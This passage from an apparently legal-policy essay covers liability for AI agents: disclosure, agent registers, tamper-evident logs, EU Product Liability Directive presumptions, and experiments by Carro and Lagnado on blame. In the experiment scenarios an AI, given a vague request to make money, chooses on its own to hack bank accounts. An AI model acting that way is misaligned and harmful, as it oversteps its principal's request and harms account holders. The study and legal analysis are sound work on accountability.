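The *2025 AI Agent Index*, by Staufer and colleagues, surveyed 30 leading agents already in use. It found that most developers share little information about safety, evaluations and effects on society, according to *Governance & Regulation*, an online overview of rules for AI agents. The evidence may still exist, since a company can keep excellent records without publishing them. But the lack of public information makes a due diligence claim harder to start, because the victim has to guess which precautions the company neglected.

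Litigation may instead produce evidence of what a company knew. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the company knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about safety. If the case continues, disclosure could reveal much more about the warnings before the Hugging Face intrusion than Hugging Face could have discovered on its own.

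Several writers want to register agents before anything goes wrong. In 2024, Chaffer and colleagues proposed ETHOS, a global register on a blockchain, a shared database that is difficult to alter. It would identify agents with non-transferable digital tokens and help monitor whether they comply with the rules. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes linking each registered agent to one or more identified legal persons and attaching legal terms that software checks while the agent runs. It points out that current technical protocols can show that an agent exists and that somebody authorised it, but not who is legally responsible for it.

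Registration would help most with role-based attribution, because the register could name the company that gave the agent its job. It would help much less with the control tests, because it would not show whether someone else had told the agent what to do. Registers also depend on honest registration, and a spy agency would be unlikely to list its hacking agents under its own name.

Applying the control tests requires logs of what happened during the job. A useful log would record the user's prompt, the deployer's instructions and permissions at the time, each action the agent took, and exactly what a person saw before approving a step. It should also be tamper-evident, so that deleting an entry leaves a trace. Such a log may contain the client's private correspondence, which is a good reason to let a court see the relevant part and keep the rest confidential.

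### How the Product Liability Directive eases proof

The EU's Product Liability Directive lets claimants seek evidence from a manufacturer, but only for the kinds of harm it covers. Suppose a family asks an AI agent to tidy a folder and its photographs disappear. The family must first present enough facts and evidence to make its claim plausible, perhaps the instruction it gave and a list of the missing files. The court can then order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence it holds, such as logs and test results. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets.

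If the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes a defect if the claimant proves that the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage, or that an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage. If the claimant establishes a defect and the loss is typical of such a defect, the court presumes that the defect caused the loss.

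A further presumption applies when the claimant still faces excessive difficulties after disclosure, particularly because of technical complexity. The claimant then only has to show that a defect, or its causal link to the damage, is likely. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions. The family must always prove its loss.

A company that never kept logs has none to disclose, so the penalty for withholding evidence may not apply to it. The family could still rely on the obvious malfunction or the technical difficulty, but a company that kept no logs should not be better off than one that kept them and refused to hand them over. A separate duty to keep logs would solve this problem.

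These rules do not decide who controlled an agent or cover the supplier's business loss, but a legislature could adapt them. If a deployer withheld its logs or failed to keep the ones the law required, a court could presume that the deployer had authorised the harmful step unless the deployer proved otherwise. The supplier would then have a realistic chance of succeeding even under the effective control test.

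### How people assign cause and blame

Jurors may have their own ideas about who caused the harm. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, ran five online experiments with about 690 people in Britain and the United States. Participants read about an AI system that hacked bank accounts, then rated each party from 0 to 100 on how far it had caused the harm, how much blame it deserved and how well it could have foreseen the outcome. They also judged how likely the harm would have been without that party's contribution.

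In the first experiment, a user asked the AI to "generate money quickly" and the AI chose to hack the accounts. The 50 participants gave the user an average causal rating of 42 and the AI 80. The second experiment varied what the user asked for. When the user explicitly ordered the hacking, the causal ratings were 82 for the user and 62 for the AI. When the AI chose the method, the ratings were 51 for the user and 80 for the AI. These ratings hardly changed when the AI also chose the goal.

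The third experiment swapped the roles, and participants judged the same conduct differently depending on whether a human or an AI did it. A human who ordered an AI to hack the accounts had received a causal rating of 82, but an AI that gave a human the same order received 56. A human who chose to hack when carrying out a vague request received 93, and an AI that did the same received 80.

The fourth experiment added the developer. In one version, the developer had found in testing that its model could attack banks but released it anyway to beat competitors, and a malicious user then ordered the hacking. Participants rated the developer and the user as similar causes of the harm, but thought the developer was better able to foresee it. In the other version, the developer had skipped the tests and the AI chose to hack. Participants rated the developer's causal role about as highly as the AI's,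 and adding the developer significantly lowered the user's rating. The developer's causal and blame ratings did not differ significantly between the two versions. A court, however, might consider ignoring a known danger much worse than failing to look for one.

The last experiment described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. The user who had made only the vague request received a causal rating of 25, compared with 51 when participants read about a single system, although the user's conduct was the same in both cases. A lawyer defending a user would therefore have good reason to show the jury a detailed diagram of the software.

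Carro and Lagnado consider their work relevant to law because judgments about legal causation often rely on common sense. Intuitions like these could influence jury verdicts. They also matter for the law's legitimacy. If the law always held the user responsible and never the developer, many people might consider it unfair, and legislators would have to justify it.

But participants read an agreed account of what everyone had done, while a real jury would have to work that out from incomplete logs and conflicting expert testimony. They also judged only one kind of crime, and no money depended on their answers. Even if every jury agreed with their ratings, that would not show which rule is right. In several versions, participants assigned the largest causal role to the AI, which cannot pay damages. The case for a rule also depends on whether it encourages monitoring, whether victims can prove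 what it requires and who can afford the loss, none of which the experiments measured.
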